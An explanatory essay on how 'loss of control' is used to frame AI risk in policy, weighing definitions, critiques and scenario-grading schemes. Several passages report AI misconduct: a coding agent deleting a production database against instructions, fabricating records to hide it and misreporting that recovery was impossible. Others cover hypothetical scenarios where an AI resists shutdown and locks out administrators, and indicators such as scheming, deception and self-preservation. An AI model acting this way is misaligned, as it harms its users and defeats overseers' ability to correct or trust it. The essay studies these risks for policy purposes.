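# Defenses of "loss of control" as a framing of AI risk for policy

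## What "loss of control" means in AI policy

Governments, AI companies and safety researchers commonly use "loss of control" for scenarios in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have written the phrase into rules and bills, and several companies use it in their safety policies. Critics think the name is poor because it reduces a broad problem, misalignment, to one scenario, rogue AI, in which an autonomous system acts against its operators' wishes and resists correction. People often use "loss of control" and "misalignment" interchangeably, so judging this criticism or the replies to it requires keeping the two terms distinct.

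### Misalignment and loss of control

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals that differ from what its developers, its users or society intend. ("Goals" here means the outcomes the system's behaviour tends to bring about, and doesn't imply that it has a mind.) Developers train modern systems on examples and feedback rather than writing goals into them line by line, and the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes two ways this can go wrong. In one experiment, people under time pressure rated text summaries that an AI system had written. Training on those ratings made the summaries more convincing but less accurate, and many contained invented quotations that the raters thought were real. In another, researchers rewarded a system for picking up a coin in a video game, but at first the coin was always in the same place. The system learned to go to that place, and kept going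 there when the coin was somewhere else.

Misalignment is always relative to somebody. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* that when a developer trains a model to refuse certain requests, the model is aligned with the developer but its users have less control over it.

A misaligned system can still be easy to stop. In 2025 an AI coding agent wiped an entire production database, the live data that a business runs on, despite explicit instructions to change nothing. It is debatable whether the agent had a "goal", but it acted against its user's intentions. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a study from the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, notes that regaining control was simple. Uuk and colleagues make the general point that good enough safety measures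 can keep an unaligned system under control, but they add that researchers dispute whether any measures would be good enough for a highly capable one.

For the reverse case, suppose that every electricity company in a country uses AI systems to balance its grid, and the systems do exactly what the companies ask. Prices fall. The engineers who could run the grid by hand retire, and nobody trains replacements. Twenty years later, parliament wants people to do the work again. The systems would obey an order to stop, but nobody can safely give it, because hospitals would lose power. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) counts it as "accidental" loss of control when people depend on AI for so long that they lose the skills to live without it or can no longer decide together to switch it off.

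The grid would not count as an example under the definition used by Uuk and colleagues, who place loss of control at the point where developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system. They hold that alignment is sufficient for control, in the sense that a system which robustly pursues its developer's objectives will remain controllable. One could also object that people already depend on electricity without having lost control of it. That objection is reasonable while the engineers are still around, since they can check the software's decisions and correct them. Once they have gone, people can still give orders but nobody knows which orders to give, and it becomes hard to say what their control consists of.

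In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) distinguish losing control of an AI system from losing the ability to steer the world towards what people want, which the phrase "loss of control" tends to blur together. They observe that writers often assume the first leads to the second without showing how. In the grid example, people lose the ability to steer the world towards what they want while losing very little control of the AI system.

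### The International AI Safety Report's definition

Most later writers start from the definition in the *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific review that governments initiated at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominate experts to advise on it. The first full edition, published in January 2025, defines a loss of control scenario as one in which one or more general-purpose AI systems (systems that can do many kinds of task) come to operate "outside of anyone's control", with "no clear path to regaining control". It defines control as the ability to oversee a system and to adjust or halt its behaviour when it acts in unwanted ways.

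A year later, in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) kept "no clear path" in the executive summary and glossary, but wrote in the chapter on loss of control that regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible".

The two versions usually pick out the same cases, but "no clear path" describes what people know, while the chapter's newer wording describes the remedy itself. Under the older wording, a cheap remedy might exist that nobody has found. Stix and colleagues had also asked whether the older wording covers scenarios in which people could regain control, but only with extreme difficulty and at great expense. The newer wording does cover them, which matters for the electricity grid, where the way to regain control is clear but ruinously expensive.

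It also means that loss of control, so defined, need not be irreversible, since there may be a realistic way back to the earlier state. Gruetzemacher bases a scheme for emergencies on whether recovery is possible. If it is possible but extremely costly, governments need a plan for containing the system and removing the threat. Only work done beforehand can help if recovery is impossible.

The 2025 edition also divides loss of control into two kinds. In active loss of control, AI systems behave in ways that undermine human control, for instance by hiding what they are doing or making themselves hard to shut down. Someone may design or instruct a system to do this out of malice, to protect it from interference, or because they believe humanity should give way to superior machines. Discussion more often concerns systems that do it because they are misaligned.

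In passive loss of control, people stop exercising meaningful oversight. The decisions they hand over may be too opaque, complex or fast to check. They may trust the system so much that they stop checking, a well-known habit with older kinds of automation. Or they may delegate more than they would like because a competitor is doing so. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 14 practitioners, from security engineers to digital investigators, and reports a similar pattern with today's AI agents. As an agent proves useful, its operators review its work less critically, lose track of what it has done, and gradually cede authority without meaning to. These findings are expert impressions, not measurements, but they describe ordinary workplaces and don't involve hostile AI.

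Passive loss of control is close to what Kulveit and colleagues called gradual disempowerment in 2025, in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces them, without any coordinated AI bid for power. Writers use these terms differently. Gruetzemacher classifies gradual disempowerment as loss of control, while Chin and colleagues note that Kulveit and colleagues did not explicitly present it that way. Other writers instead contrast fast "decisive" scenarios with slow "accumulative" ones. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) found that meanings of "loss of control" range from a sudden breakout from a laboratory to a slow growth of dependence.

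The definition in the *International AI Safety Report* allows for both active and passive loss of control, but the chapter on the subject is almost entirely about the active kind in both editions. The 2025 edition spends one paragraph on the passive kind before turning to the scenarios that researchers discuss more often. The 2026 edition moves it to a footnote and a glossary entry, and partly covers similar scenarios in a separate chapter on human autonomy. A critic who calls the term narrow and a defender who calls it broad can therefore both cite the report.

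### How the phrase became the usual name

The worry is as old as computing (Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener both voiced it), but the phrase is recent in policy. In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, governments referred to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", which mentions both control and alignment but adopts neither as the name for the problem. The January 2025 definition gave officials a fixed term. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a California statute and a US Senate bill all used it before the end of that year, each with its own wording.

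Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works on the dangers of advanced AI and found that most did not contain the phrase "loss of control", so they had to decide for themselves which scenarios qualified. They suspect the phrase was missing because it is new.

In Britain, "loss of control" is now used as a heading for other people's warnings. In October 2025 Sir Ken McCallum, the head of the domestic security service MI5, spoke of autonomous AI systems "which may evade human oversight and control", and added that he was not forecasting Hollywood scenarios. The House of Lords Library, which briefs members of the upper chamber, put his remark under "loss of control" in a briefing for a debate in January 2026. The briefing also quotes a recent statement by the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, that loss of control "warrants close attention", and describes work on control and alignment at the AI Security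 Institute, the government body that tests advanced models.

Companies use the term less uniformly. According to Chin and colleagues, Elon Musk's xAI names loss of control and malicious use as its two major categories of AI risk, and Meta and the South Korean company NAVER address loss of control in their safety policies. Google DeepMind discusses models that might undermine human control, but under the heading of misalignment.

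The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, runs a Loss of Control Observatory, which collects publicly posted conversations with AI systems and looks for deception and similar behaviour. It has documented hundreds of incidents. These are warning signs that fall far short of the definition above, and Bollinger and colleagues, who admire the project, write that nobody has yet confirmed a case of loss of control. The campaign group ControlAI uses the phrase for the most extreme outcomes. It wants governments to ban the development of superintelligent AI because losing control of it could threaten human existence.

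By July 2026 these groups were working from a common document, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Casper and Mindermann (2026) were among its lead writers. The agenda lists loss of control as a separate policy area, alongside others such as cyber misuse and child safety. Its contributors included staff of the British institute, the EU's AI Office, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and ControlAI.

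### Framing, and what makes a framing useful to officials

A framing is the choice of which part of a problem to name and put first. It shapes what people notice and what they then propose. A government that calls its road deaths a drink-driving problem will buy breath tests, while one that calls them a problem of dangerous roads will build crash barriers, even though both descriptions may be true.

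The remedies that the House of Lords Library lists under loss of control show the effect. RAND, a research organisation that the British government commissioned to study the subject, recommends criteria for detecting an incident, procedures for escalating it and measures to contain it. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, wants countries to agree on an off switch. These measures suit a machine that resists its operators, but would do little for the country that cannot turn off its grid. However, the Center also advises keeping autonomous AI out of critical infrastructure such as energy and water, which would have helped that country a good deal.

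A framing is policy-legible when an official can tell from it what event people fear, who must act, and when. "AI systems may come to have values unlike ours" gives an official none of this information. "An AI model copies itself to servers that its developer does not control" is much more legible because it describes a specific event, the developer is the obvious party to act, and the time to act is before anyone deploys a model with that ability. A scenario can be legible even if it is unlikely.

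"Loss of control" itself may not pass the test. Stix and colleagues complain that policymakers still lack an "actionable" definition, and they expect false alarms over minor events and missed signs of serious ones. They want an operational definition, one precise enough to decide whether a given event counts. On their reading, the wiped database counts under the EU's definition but not under the *International AI Safety Report*'s. In the essay *Engineering a Safer World*, a former risk modeller at the AI Security Institute calls the concept "slippery" and difficult to communicate about.

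People who defend the phrase nonetheless do so on four separate grounds, and it is seldom the same people who offer each:

- Officials can prepare for a concrete scenario, and "loss of control" gives them one where "misalignment" does not.
- Most of the stakes lie in the tail, the low-probability, very high-loss end of the range of possible outcomes, so policy should put that end first.
- Gradual failures also end in irreversible loss of control, so the phrase covers them as well as sudden ones.
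- The term was always meant broadly, and the picture of a rogue machine is a misreading of it.

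## The charge that the phrase narrows misalignment to rogue AI

All four defences answer the complaint that "loss of control" makes people think only of rogue AI. Chin and colleagues give the most support for this complaint, although they don't object to the phrase itself. They reviewed how researchers and companies use it and found that it typically refers to a takeover by a capable, misaligned system. Most definitions describe people losing control of the AI. Few writers, even those who discuss the subject at length, explain what control is or exactly what people would lose.

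### A definition that starts from people's goals

Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. A goal doesn't count if it would come about anyway, so nobody controls the sunrise. Winning the lottery doesn't count either, because nobody can do it reliably without cheating. Whoever sets the goals may be a person, a company, a government or a looser group such as a research community. To be in control they need four things, and they lose at least some control if any of them fails:

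- They must be able to set goals, and to replace them when circumstances change. A government with a deadlocked parliament still exists, but it cannot pass laws.
- They need a working control loop, in which somebody or something senses what is happening, decides what to do, acts, and then looks again. A bus company that studies only the passengers who use its app may cut routes that elderly people depend on.
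- They need "requisite variety", a term from Ross Ashby, a pioneer of the study of control and feedback. It means enough capacity to cope with whatever the world throws at them. A heating system lacks it if it cannot keep a room warm in a blizzard.
- The people and machines that work for them must have goals that fit together. If one manager dismisses staff to cut costs while another hires staff to raise output, the company gets nothing but turnover.

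None of these examples involves a machine that resists, and only the last is a case of misalignment. Critics of the phrase usually treat loss of control as one narrow kind of misalignment, but Chin and colleagues treat misalignment as one of four ways to lose control. They want to keep the phrase and make it cover much more.

In their account, control always belongs to somebody and concerns a particular goal. They write this as a function, f(g, s), which gives "yes" if system s can reliably achieve goal g. "System" here includes staff, money and procedures as well as machines. An organisation is in control of a goal if at least one system available to it can reliably achieve that goal, so it can be in control of one goal and not of another.

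### An agency that cannot change course

Imagine a national agency that pays housing benefit. Ten years ago ministers told it to reduce fraud, so it bought a set of AI tools. One reads the applications, another scores them for risk, a third picks cases to investigate and a fourth writes the letters. Fraud fell, but a new government now decides that the agency is turning away too many families in need, and tells it to put prompt payment first.

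The director and the staff agree. But the tools were trained on ten years of decisions by caseworkers who were looking for fraud, and the supplier wants four years and a great deal of money to rebuild them. The weekly figures show how much fraud the agency has caught, but nobody counts the eligible families it has refused. Most of the caseworkers who could judge an application for themselves have left. When the remaining staff relax the risk score, the tool that picks cases to investigate flags the extra approvals as suspicious and delays them. A year later, the number of refusals has hardly changed.

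The AI has not escaped. It runs on the agency's own servers, obeys every instruction and shuts down on request. An inspector who looked for deception or self-copying would find neither, and could fairly report that the agency has its AI under control.

By Chin and colleagues' definition, the agency has lost control of its new goal. Its tools serve the goal of catching fraud but not that of paying families promptly, and it has no other system to turn to. All four requirements have failed to some degree. The agency can announce a new goal but cannot put it into effect, its figures leave out what now matters, it has too few experienced staff, and its tools work against the new policy. Chin and colleagues describe a general pattern in which an organisation buys an AI system at great expense and later finds it too costly or practically impossible to redirect it to a different goal. Barrett and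 colleagues, who come to the subject from safety engineering, make the related point that a larger system may become dangerous even if every AI in it operates exactly as its developers trained it.

Chin and colleagues cite two examples in which parts of this story have already happened. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials used AI between 2013 and 2019 to flag "high-risk" claimants and wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud. The payments company Klarna shrank its workforce and credited its AI assistant, but began hiring again after finding that service had deteriorated, especially in unusual cases.

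One could object that the agency's problem is ordinary bureaucracy, since paper rules and old software have trapped plenty of organisations in the same way. Chin and colleagues would accept this, because they hold that such losses of control have existed for a long time, and they count missed trains and lost elections among them. This breadth seems to call for some caution about their definition, since a minister who asks for a list of loss of control incidents does not want missed trains included. The definition alone cannot separate grave cases from trivial ones, because it leaves the meaning of "plausibly" and "reliably" to whoever sets the goal. They also ask whether people can recover from the failure, which the agency could do, slowly and at great cost. Their account is good at showing what the usual picture leaves out, but it would be a poor basis for invoking emergency powers.

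### The charge in three steps

The agency shows that the usual picture of loss of control is incomplete. It doesn't show that the phrase is to blame. For that, critics need a causal claim, which runs as follows:

1. People who hear "loss of control" picture a machine that resists them.
2. They therefore build tests and safeguards for that machine.
3. As a result, other failures go unwatched.

There is least evidence about what people picture when they hear the phrase. The review by Chin and colleagues establishes what writers mean by it, not what readers take it to mean. A better test would be to give some officials a briefing that uses "loss of control" and others the same briefing with "misalignment", then ask what they would spend money on. Everyday English gives the charge little support, since people who hear that a driver lost control of a lorry imagine a skid rather than a rebellion.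 If officials do picture an AI rebellion, they may have got the idea from films or from the research itself, and might well picture the same thing whatever the risk was called.

There is far more evidence about tests and safeguards. Much of it is in company safety frameworks, where AI developers set out which dangers they test for and how they will respond. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* names loss of control as one of three areas of catastrophic risk, alongside cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons. According to Chin and colleagues, the abilities that concern Meta include carrying out AI research autonomously, recognising a test, noticing a monitor, and behaving differently in response to one. Meta also promises to publish how each of its most advanced models should behave, including that it should accept shutdown and not seek power by coercion.

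OpenAI's framework was similar in 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reproduces a passage from it that calls for safeguards against "a misaligned model circumventing human control and oversight". The passage lists several ways to show that the risk is low, such as showing that the model cannot act autonomously or lacks the access it would need to do harm. An attempt by the model to escape the closed-off environment in which it runs would be evidence against such a claim. The list also includes effective human oversight, so a company relying on it would have some reason to check whether its overseers were still paying attention.

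Work outside the companies has much the same emphasis. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* (2026) sets out an early-warning scheme with seven indicators, which Chin and colleagues list as scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, goal misgeneralisation (as with the system that learned to go to the coin's usual place) and drift in the model's behaviour. All seven concern the model rather than the people who use it. Uuk and colleagues assessed 19 experimental studies to help regulators judge the evidence on loss of control, but looked only at systems that seek power. Apollo Research likewise left gradual disempowerment out of its study.

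These tests and indicators would find nothing wrong at the benefits agency. The critics are right about that, but it is much less clear that the phrase is the reason. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses the heading "misalignment" instead, yet the ability it tracks under that heading is "stealth and situational awareness", roughly a model's capacity to act unnoticed and to understand its own circumstances. SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind expands frontier AI safety framework* (2025) reported that an earlier version had already extended the company's safety reviews to models that might resist shutdown. So a company that chose the other term still focuses on much the same kind of AI. This counts against the critics' explanation, though one company is a very small sample.

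The emphasis has more obvious explanations. AI companies test models because they make them. A developer can check before release whether a model hides what it is doing, but it can hardly check whether a benefits agency in another country will keep its caseworkers. Uuk and colleagues also explain their choice by saying that a system that actively resists correction is harder to recover from than one that is merely unpredictable. They could have made this judgement about severity whatever term they used.

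Some work on loss of control also covers behaviour other than resistance. Chin and colleagues report that xAI measures sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, as something that might make loss of control more likely. According to *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026), misalignment in current models comes mainly from training them to win approval, and shows up as sycophancy and a bias in favour of AI. A sycophantic model may lead users to trust it too much, which is closer to passive loss of control than to a breakout. The evidence therefore supports a somewhat different charge, that tests look at the model, rebellious or not, and leave out the organisation around it.

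Whether other failures go unwatched is a separate question, since a failure left out of one document may be covered elsewhere. Meta and Google both state that their frameworks deal with only some risks and that other company practices address the rest. To support the charge, critics would need to find out who is responsible for noticing each failure. A national audit office that never uses the words "loss of control" might well notice the families that the benefits agency is refusing.

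Bollinger and colleagues, who describe two threats, provide the best evidence of a gap. In the first, a "power-seeking agent" escapes from the place where it runs and gathers resources. In the second, "institutional compromise", an AI system that an organisation has legitimately installed goes beyond what its operators intended. Because today's systems already have the abilities this second threat requires, the researchers suggest that governments and others consider giving it more weight in near-term monitoring. They found that safety work concentrates on laboratory tests before release and neglects what happens once a system is running among old software and staff who don't fully understand it. Detecting a gradual handover of authority would require watching how people respond to the AI as well as what it does, and they write that no existing technical framework addresses this.

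Bollinger and colleagues' proposals would partly fill the gap. They recommend looking for signs of institutional drift in procurement records, budgets and regulatory filings, which outsiders can often obtain. The benefits agency still fits awkwardly, because its tools never exceed their instructions, but an investigator could learn a good deal from records of what it bought and whom it let go. These proposals appear in a paper about detecting loss of control, so the phrase evidently didn't stop Bollinger and colleagues from noticing the problem. It may still stop other people. Showing that would require evidence that institutions watch for these failures more closely where officials use a different name, and Chin and colleagues do not offer any.

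### Whether people had control to lose

Some critics object more fundamentally that people never had the control they are said to be losing. Edward Lee, an engineer, begins *Are We Losing Control?* (2021) by asking who "we" are. He thinks it absurd to imagine billions of people collectively controlling anything, and doubts that engineers, investors or politicians are in charge either. In his view, engineers' tools and existing software shape technology more than their decisions do, although engineers like to think that they design it from the top down. Users then determine which products survive and spread. Lee borrows an image from the French philosopher Alain, who wrote that the sea designs Brittany's fishing boats, in the sense that badly made boats sink and so nobody copies them.

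Lee (2024) concludes in *Are We In Control?* that laws aimed only at companies and engineers will disappoint. The main example is privacy law, where people click through the notices and give up their data anyway. Lee thinks the best anyone can do is nudge the process with incentives, penalties and education, and adds that even if every design decision were ethical, we would have little assurance of a good outcome.

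The objection usefully corrects the idea that people were firmly in charge until AI came along, but it is weaker as an argument against worrying about loss of control. Lee ends by saying that gentle nudges can redirect a supertanker, and someone who can reliably do that is in control as Chin and colleagues define it. Chin and colleagues give a similar reply to other theorists who call control a fantasy. They argue that the recommended alternatives, such as shaping conditions instead of issuing commands, are themselves close to forms of control. They also cite the ozone layer as an example of humanity acting together. Scientists detected its thinning, governments banned the chemicals responsible, and the layer has gradually begun to recover. People could lose the ability to do such things, whether or not it is called control.

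Another objection is that control isn't always good. Chin and colleagues discuss the philosopher Sven Nyholm, who argued in 2022 that self-control is usually good but control over others may not be, with slavery as the extreme case. Some forms of control over AI might therefore be undesirable too. Vacek replied in 2023, defending limited but considerable control over AI. Chin and colleagues avoid the dispute by arguing that people could keep control of what they care about, such as their food supply, without directly controlling AI systems.

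The objection is more pressing where people use AI to control one another. Chin and colleagues note that a government can strengthen its own control at its citizens' expense, and that AI may make this easier. Such a government might have its AI systems under perfect control. The benefits agency raises the same problem on a smaller scale. Its applicants never had any say over the tools used to judge them, and putting the director back in charge would not by itself give them any.

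## The argument that policymakers need concrete scenarios

Several people who study loss of control defend the subject on the practical ground that it can be checked. An inspector can find out whether a hospital is still able to switch off its AI system, for example, but cannot visit a company and look for misalignment. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *An AI Loss of Control "Warning Shot"* (2026), an interview about the institute's early-warning scheme, the researcher Ritika Verma describes the work as an attempt to turn "a diffuse, abstract risk" into signals that governments can act on. Verma says policymakers "need to know when to intervene".

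### What a rule needs

Spelled out, the reasoning has four steps:

1. An enforceable rule needs an event to prevent or respond to, a party who is responsible, an observable trigger, and somebody with the power to act.
2. A concrete scenario supplies all four, at least in draft, because a story about how something went wrong has to mention who was running the system, what they could have noticed and what they could have done about it.
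3. "Misalignment" and "erosion of human influence" supply none of the four until somebody turns them into events.
4. Officials should therefore work from scenarios, and "loss of control" is a good name for the problem because it leads people to write them.

Trying to draft a law is an easy way to test the third step. A statute requiring developers to ensure that their models were not misaligned would have to specify whose intentions count, and no existing test could show that a model met the standard. A statute against eroding human influence would be even harder to enforce, because no single company causes the erosion and it doesn't happen on a particular day.

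"CyberChain Reaction", a short scenario that Nidhi Kalra and Benjamin Boudreaux published in 2025, illustrates the second step. Stix and colleagues reproduce it in their study for Apollo Research. In the scenario, a security AI cuts cyberattacks so sharply that organisations in many sectors have adopted it by 2027. The next year it begins to pursue perfect security. It floods staff with alerts, treats slow human decisions as a risk and locks administrators out of their own systems. When people try to shut it down, it treats them as attackers. Hospitals and ports slow drastically. People eventually take the systems offline, but the AI is also in the backups and firmware (the software built into hardware), so recovery takes a long time.

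A health ministry could turn this story into a duty on hospitals:

| What a rule needs | What happens in the scenario | What the duty could require |
|---|---|---|
| An event | The AI locks administrators out | No security system may remove an administrator's access unless a named person approves |
| A responsible party | Organisations adopt the AI and rely on it | The hospital's chief executive answers for compliance, and the supplier must provide a way to remove the product |
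| An observable trigger | Administrators lose their privileges | The hospital reports the first unapproved loss of access within an hour |
| A power to act | People disconnect the systems, but late | The national cybersecurity agency may order every hospital that uses the product to disconnect it |

The story also suggests that the hospital could prepare by keeping one administrator account out of the AI's reach, storing copies of patient records offline, and practising working for a day without the system. An inspector could check these measures without deciding whether the AI was misaligned or merely faulty, which helps because people may argue about the cause for months after an incident. The AI in the story has no ambitions of its own and keeps optimising for security without detecting the damage, unlike the rebelling machine that critics associate with "loss of control".

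However, the ministry had to add a lot to the story, which doesn't show that an hour is the right deadline or that a national agency should have the power to disconnect hospitals. A rule drawn from one story may also fit only that story. This rule would miss a system that never locked anybody out but sent so many alerts that the staff stopped reading them. So the second step holds only in its weaker form, which is that a scenario gives officials a first draft.

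### How Apollo Research graded the scenarios

Stix and colleagues wanted to learn what researchers mean by loss of control when they describe it in detail. They started with definitions, but these disagreed, so they turned to scenarios. From the 130 works they reviewed, they kept passages that explained how an outcome came about, either as a narrative or as a detailed argument. Forty of these scenarios fit at least one of four definitions, taken from the *International AI Safety Report*, the Singapore Consensus, the EU's code of practice and a US Senate bill.

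Their last filter was money. A scenario counted as concrete only if it described the outcome well enough for them to estimate its economic cost, and just 12 of the 40 did:

| Outcome | Scenarios | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | 4 | $543.5 trillion each |
| Engineered pandemic | 2 | $120 trillion and $14.4 trillion |
| Economic disruption | 1 | $16.7 trillion |
| Disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 | $13.3 trillion and $2.26 trillion |
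| War | 1 | $5.5 trillion |
| Manipulation of people | 1 | $6.32 billion a year |
| Cybersecurity incident | 1 | $3 billion |

Stix and colleagues acknowledge that these figures are rough. For a scenario in which AI systems cause blackouts, they assumed that 5 to 15 per cent of electricity demand in the EU and the United States goes unmet for three months, then multiplied the shortfall by an estimate of what undelivered electricity costs the economy. For "CyberChain Reaction" they scaled up the damage from Hurricanes Sandy and Maria to the whole United States. This gave a range from $1.28 trillion to $25.4 trillion, and the table shows the midpoint. For extinction they averaged the world's wealth with a 2004 estimate based on a value of $50,000 per life.

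They plotted the 12 scenarios on a graph with two axes. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun. In their comparison, interrupting the harm is like stopping a row of dominoes halfway through its fall, and doesn't include standing the fallen ones up again. They then divided the graph into three grades:

- **Deviation** covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience but are fairly easy to contain.
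- **Bounded loss of control** covers events that cause great damage and are difficult to contain, though people can do it, perhaps at great cost. Eight of the 12 scenarios are of this kind.
- **Strict loss of control** covers events that are as severe as possible and permanent, which in practice means the four extinction scenarios.

Stix and colleagues set the line between Deviation and Bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion in losses. They took the figure from a 2011 US government risk assessment, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it caused losses of $1 billion or more, and adjusted it for inflation. The 2025 incident in which an AI agent wiped a company's database falls below the line, as does one in which an agent bought a product when its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option.

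None of the 12 scenarios falls below the line, and Stix and colleagues infer that the term "loss of control" doesn't cover smaller events. That inference seems hasty. People who write about the future dangers of AI choose large disasters because those are what worry them, so the lack of small ones may reflect only what authors find worth describing. The line is still useful, because any cut-off would be somewhat arbitrary and American officials already know this one.

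Apollo Research recommends different legal obligations and emergency responses for each grade. It argues that treating the grades alike would lead governments to overreact to minor failures and prepare too little for serious crises.

If "loss of control" naturally led people to write concrete scenarios, more than 12 of the 40 would probably have met the test. Stix and colleagues call the number low and ask for more research. The phrase may encourage concreteness, but most of the scenarios written about it so far are vague about how things end.

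### Limiting what an AI system can do

Having graded the outcomes, Stix and colleagues ask what officials can do about them now. One could imagine a rule based on a model's abilities, such as a ban on releasing any model that can copy itself. They think it is too early for this. Researchers don't agree on which abilities would lead to loss of control, how these combine, or how strong they would have to be. Somebody who deploys an AI system does, however, know where it will run and what it will have access to. Their advice covers three things:

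- **Deployment context** is what the system is for and where it operates. An AI that transcribes old documents for an army poses much less danger than one that helps choose targets. Critical infrastructure, the military and AI research itself all call for special care, and some uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, should be ruled out whatever the benefits.
- **Affordances** are the means a system has of affecting the world, such as internet access or the ability to run code. It should have only those it needs.
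- **Permissions** are what it may do with those means. They should be as narrow as the task allows, a principle that computer security has long followed.

They illustrate this with an AI assistant that manages a user's email. Its designers propose to give it access to the user's calendar, files and the internet, and to let it read, send and delete messages. It can do the job without the internet, and it doesn't need to delete messages because archiving them tidies the inbox just as well. Its remaining access can be narrower too. It might see only one folder of files and the times when the user is busy, without the appointment details. The user might approve each message before it goes out.

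The checklist is the most practical part of the study, and it relies very little on the pricing exercise. It works whether the eventual failure comes from misalignment or an ordinary fault. It also looks slightly beyond the AI system itself, since Stix and colleagues tell deployers to weigh the human oversight they lose each time they grant a new permission. A benefits agency that had weighed that loss ten years ago might have kept more of its caseworkers. But the checklist doesn't cover whether the agency could later give its tools a different goal, which turned out to be its main problem. Stix and colleagues also expect competition between companies and between states to weaken such restrictions.

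### Knowing when to act

An official with a list of scenarios still has to recognise when one has begun. In a RAND study, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. Developers' safety frameworks differ on how to escalate a problem. Governments rely largely on tests that developers run before release, but a model may behave differently once it is in use, and anyone can modify an openly published model with little oversight.

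Most of RAND's recommendations name who should act. Governments should agree on a shared definition of loss of control, keep track of large computing resources, consider making developers report incidents, and protect employees who raise the alarm. Developers should write escalation procedures, rehearse them regularly, and prepare ways to contain a system quickly. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anybody notices, and that firewalls and malware detection may not be enough. The recommendations assign responsibility and some powers to act, but they still don't specify what should trigger action.

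The Institute for Security and Technology tries to supply it. Its researchers ran two crisis exercises and concluded that policymakers knew little about what loss of control might involve. They then borrowed a method that American intelligence analysts developed during the Cold War to spot preparations for an attack. An "indicator" is a behaviour to watch for, and an "indication" is a documented case of it. The scheme combines its seven indicators into a scale of warning levels:

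- **Level 0:** no indications anywhere.
- **Level 1:** indications only in research or controlled tests.
- **Level 2:** isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same indicator.
- **Level 3:** consistent patterns across different deployments, or two or more indicators in the same system.
- **Level 4:** widespread incidents, three or more indicators in a single case, evidence of strategic concealment, and measurable harm.
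- **Level 5:** control mechanisms have failed, correction doesn't work, and people are suffering harm on a large scale.

According to Verma, the step from Level 3 to Level 4 depends on whether people can still reverse what is happening. They can at Level 3, but may be starting to lose that ability at Level 4. The scheme leaves open which level the world has reached.

The wiped database incident has three of the four features of Level 4 on the scale. After deleting the data, the agent created more than 4,000 fake user records, which hid the deletion, and falsely told its user that nobody could restore the original. The institute counts this as deception, self-preservation and scheming, so the case combines three indicators with concealment and measurable harm. The only missing feature is that such incidents be widespread, and the wording leaves it unclear whether Level 4 requires all four.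 Stix and colleagues put the same incident in their lowest grade and don't count it as loss of control.

Apollo grades the damage an event does, while the institute's levels depend mainly on how the AI behaved. A small loss can be an important warning, and Stix and colleagues acknowledge that some deviations may be "canaries in the coal mine". Still, an official who consulted both schemes after the incident could reasonably get opposite impressions of how worried to be. Gruetzemacher has since proposed another scheme, with three classes of severity and a set of scenarios for each. Concrete categories are easy to produce, but officials will need to agree on one set before they can base duties on it.

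In the interview, the institute's Mariami Tkeshelashvili says that loss of control happens in small steps, and that the most dangerous case is one so gradual that nobody notices until it is too late. One can therefore demand observable signals and still worry about slow failures, although the signals the institute's researchers chose are all behaviours of the AI.

### Why *AI 2027* has dates

One of the four extinction scenarios that Apollo priced comes from *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a much longer story about how AI might come to exceed human abilities over the next few years. The story gives dates and quantities throughout and has two alternative endings. In the ending that Apollo used, an AI releases biological weapons in mid-2030 and kills everyone. A column in The Star, *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), reports that the team spent nearly a year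 refining hundreds of predictions before the blogger Scott Alexander helped turn them into a narrative. The columnist calls the result "rigorously researched science fiction".

The team chose this form because they found most claims about the future frustratingly vague. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the group, told the Lawfare podcast that very few people think about superintelligence through "actual concrete stories". *AI 2027* compares its approach to that of the American military, which plays out scenarios for a war over Taiwan without expecting any of them to come true in detail. Writing the whole story forced the team to notice questions and connections they would otherwise have missed. Specific predictions also let other people check, years later, who was right.

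The AI Futures Project says it wants argument rather than belief, and its *About Us* page offers $100 to anybody who finds an error and $2,500 for a good rival scenario. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, one of the scenario's co-authors, broadly agreed with the host that they had meant its overall pace and strangeness to be reasonable when they wrote it, but that many of the individual details were unlikely. The co-authors have since changed their minds about some of it.

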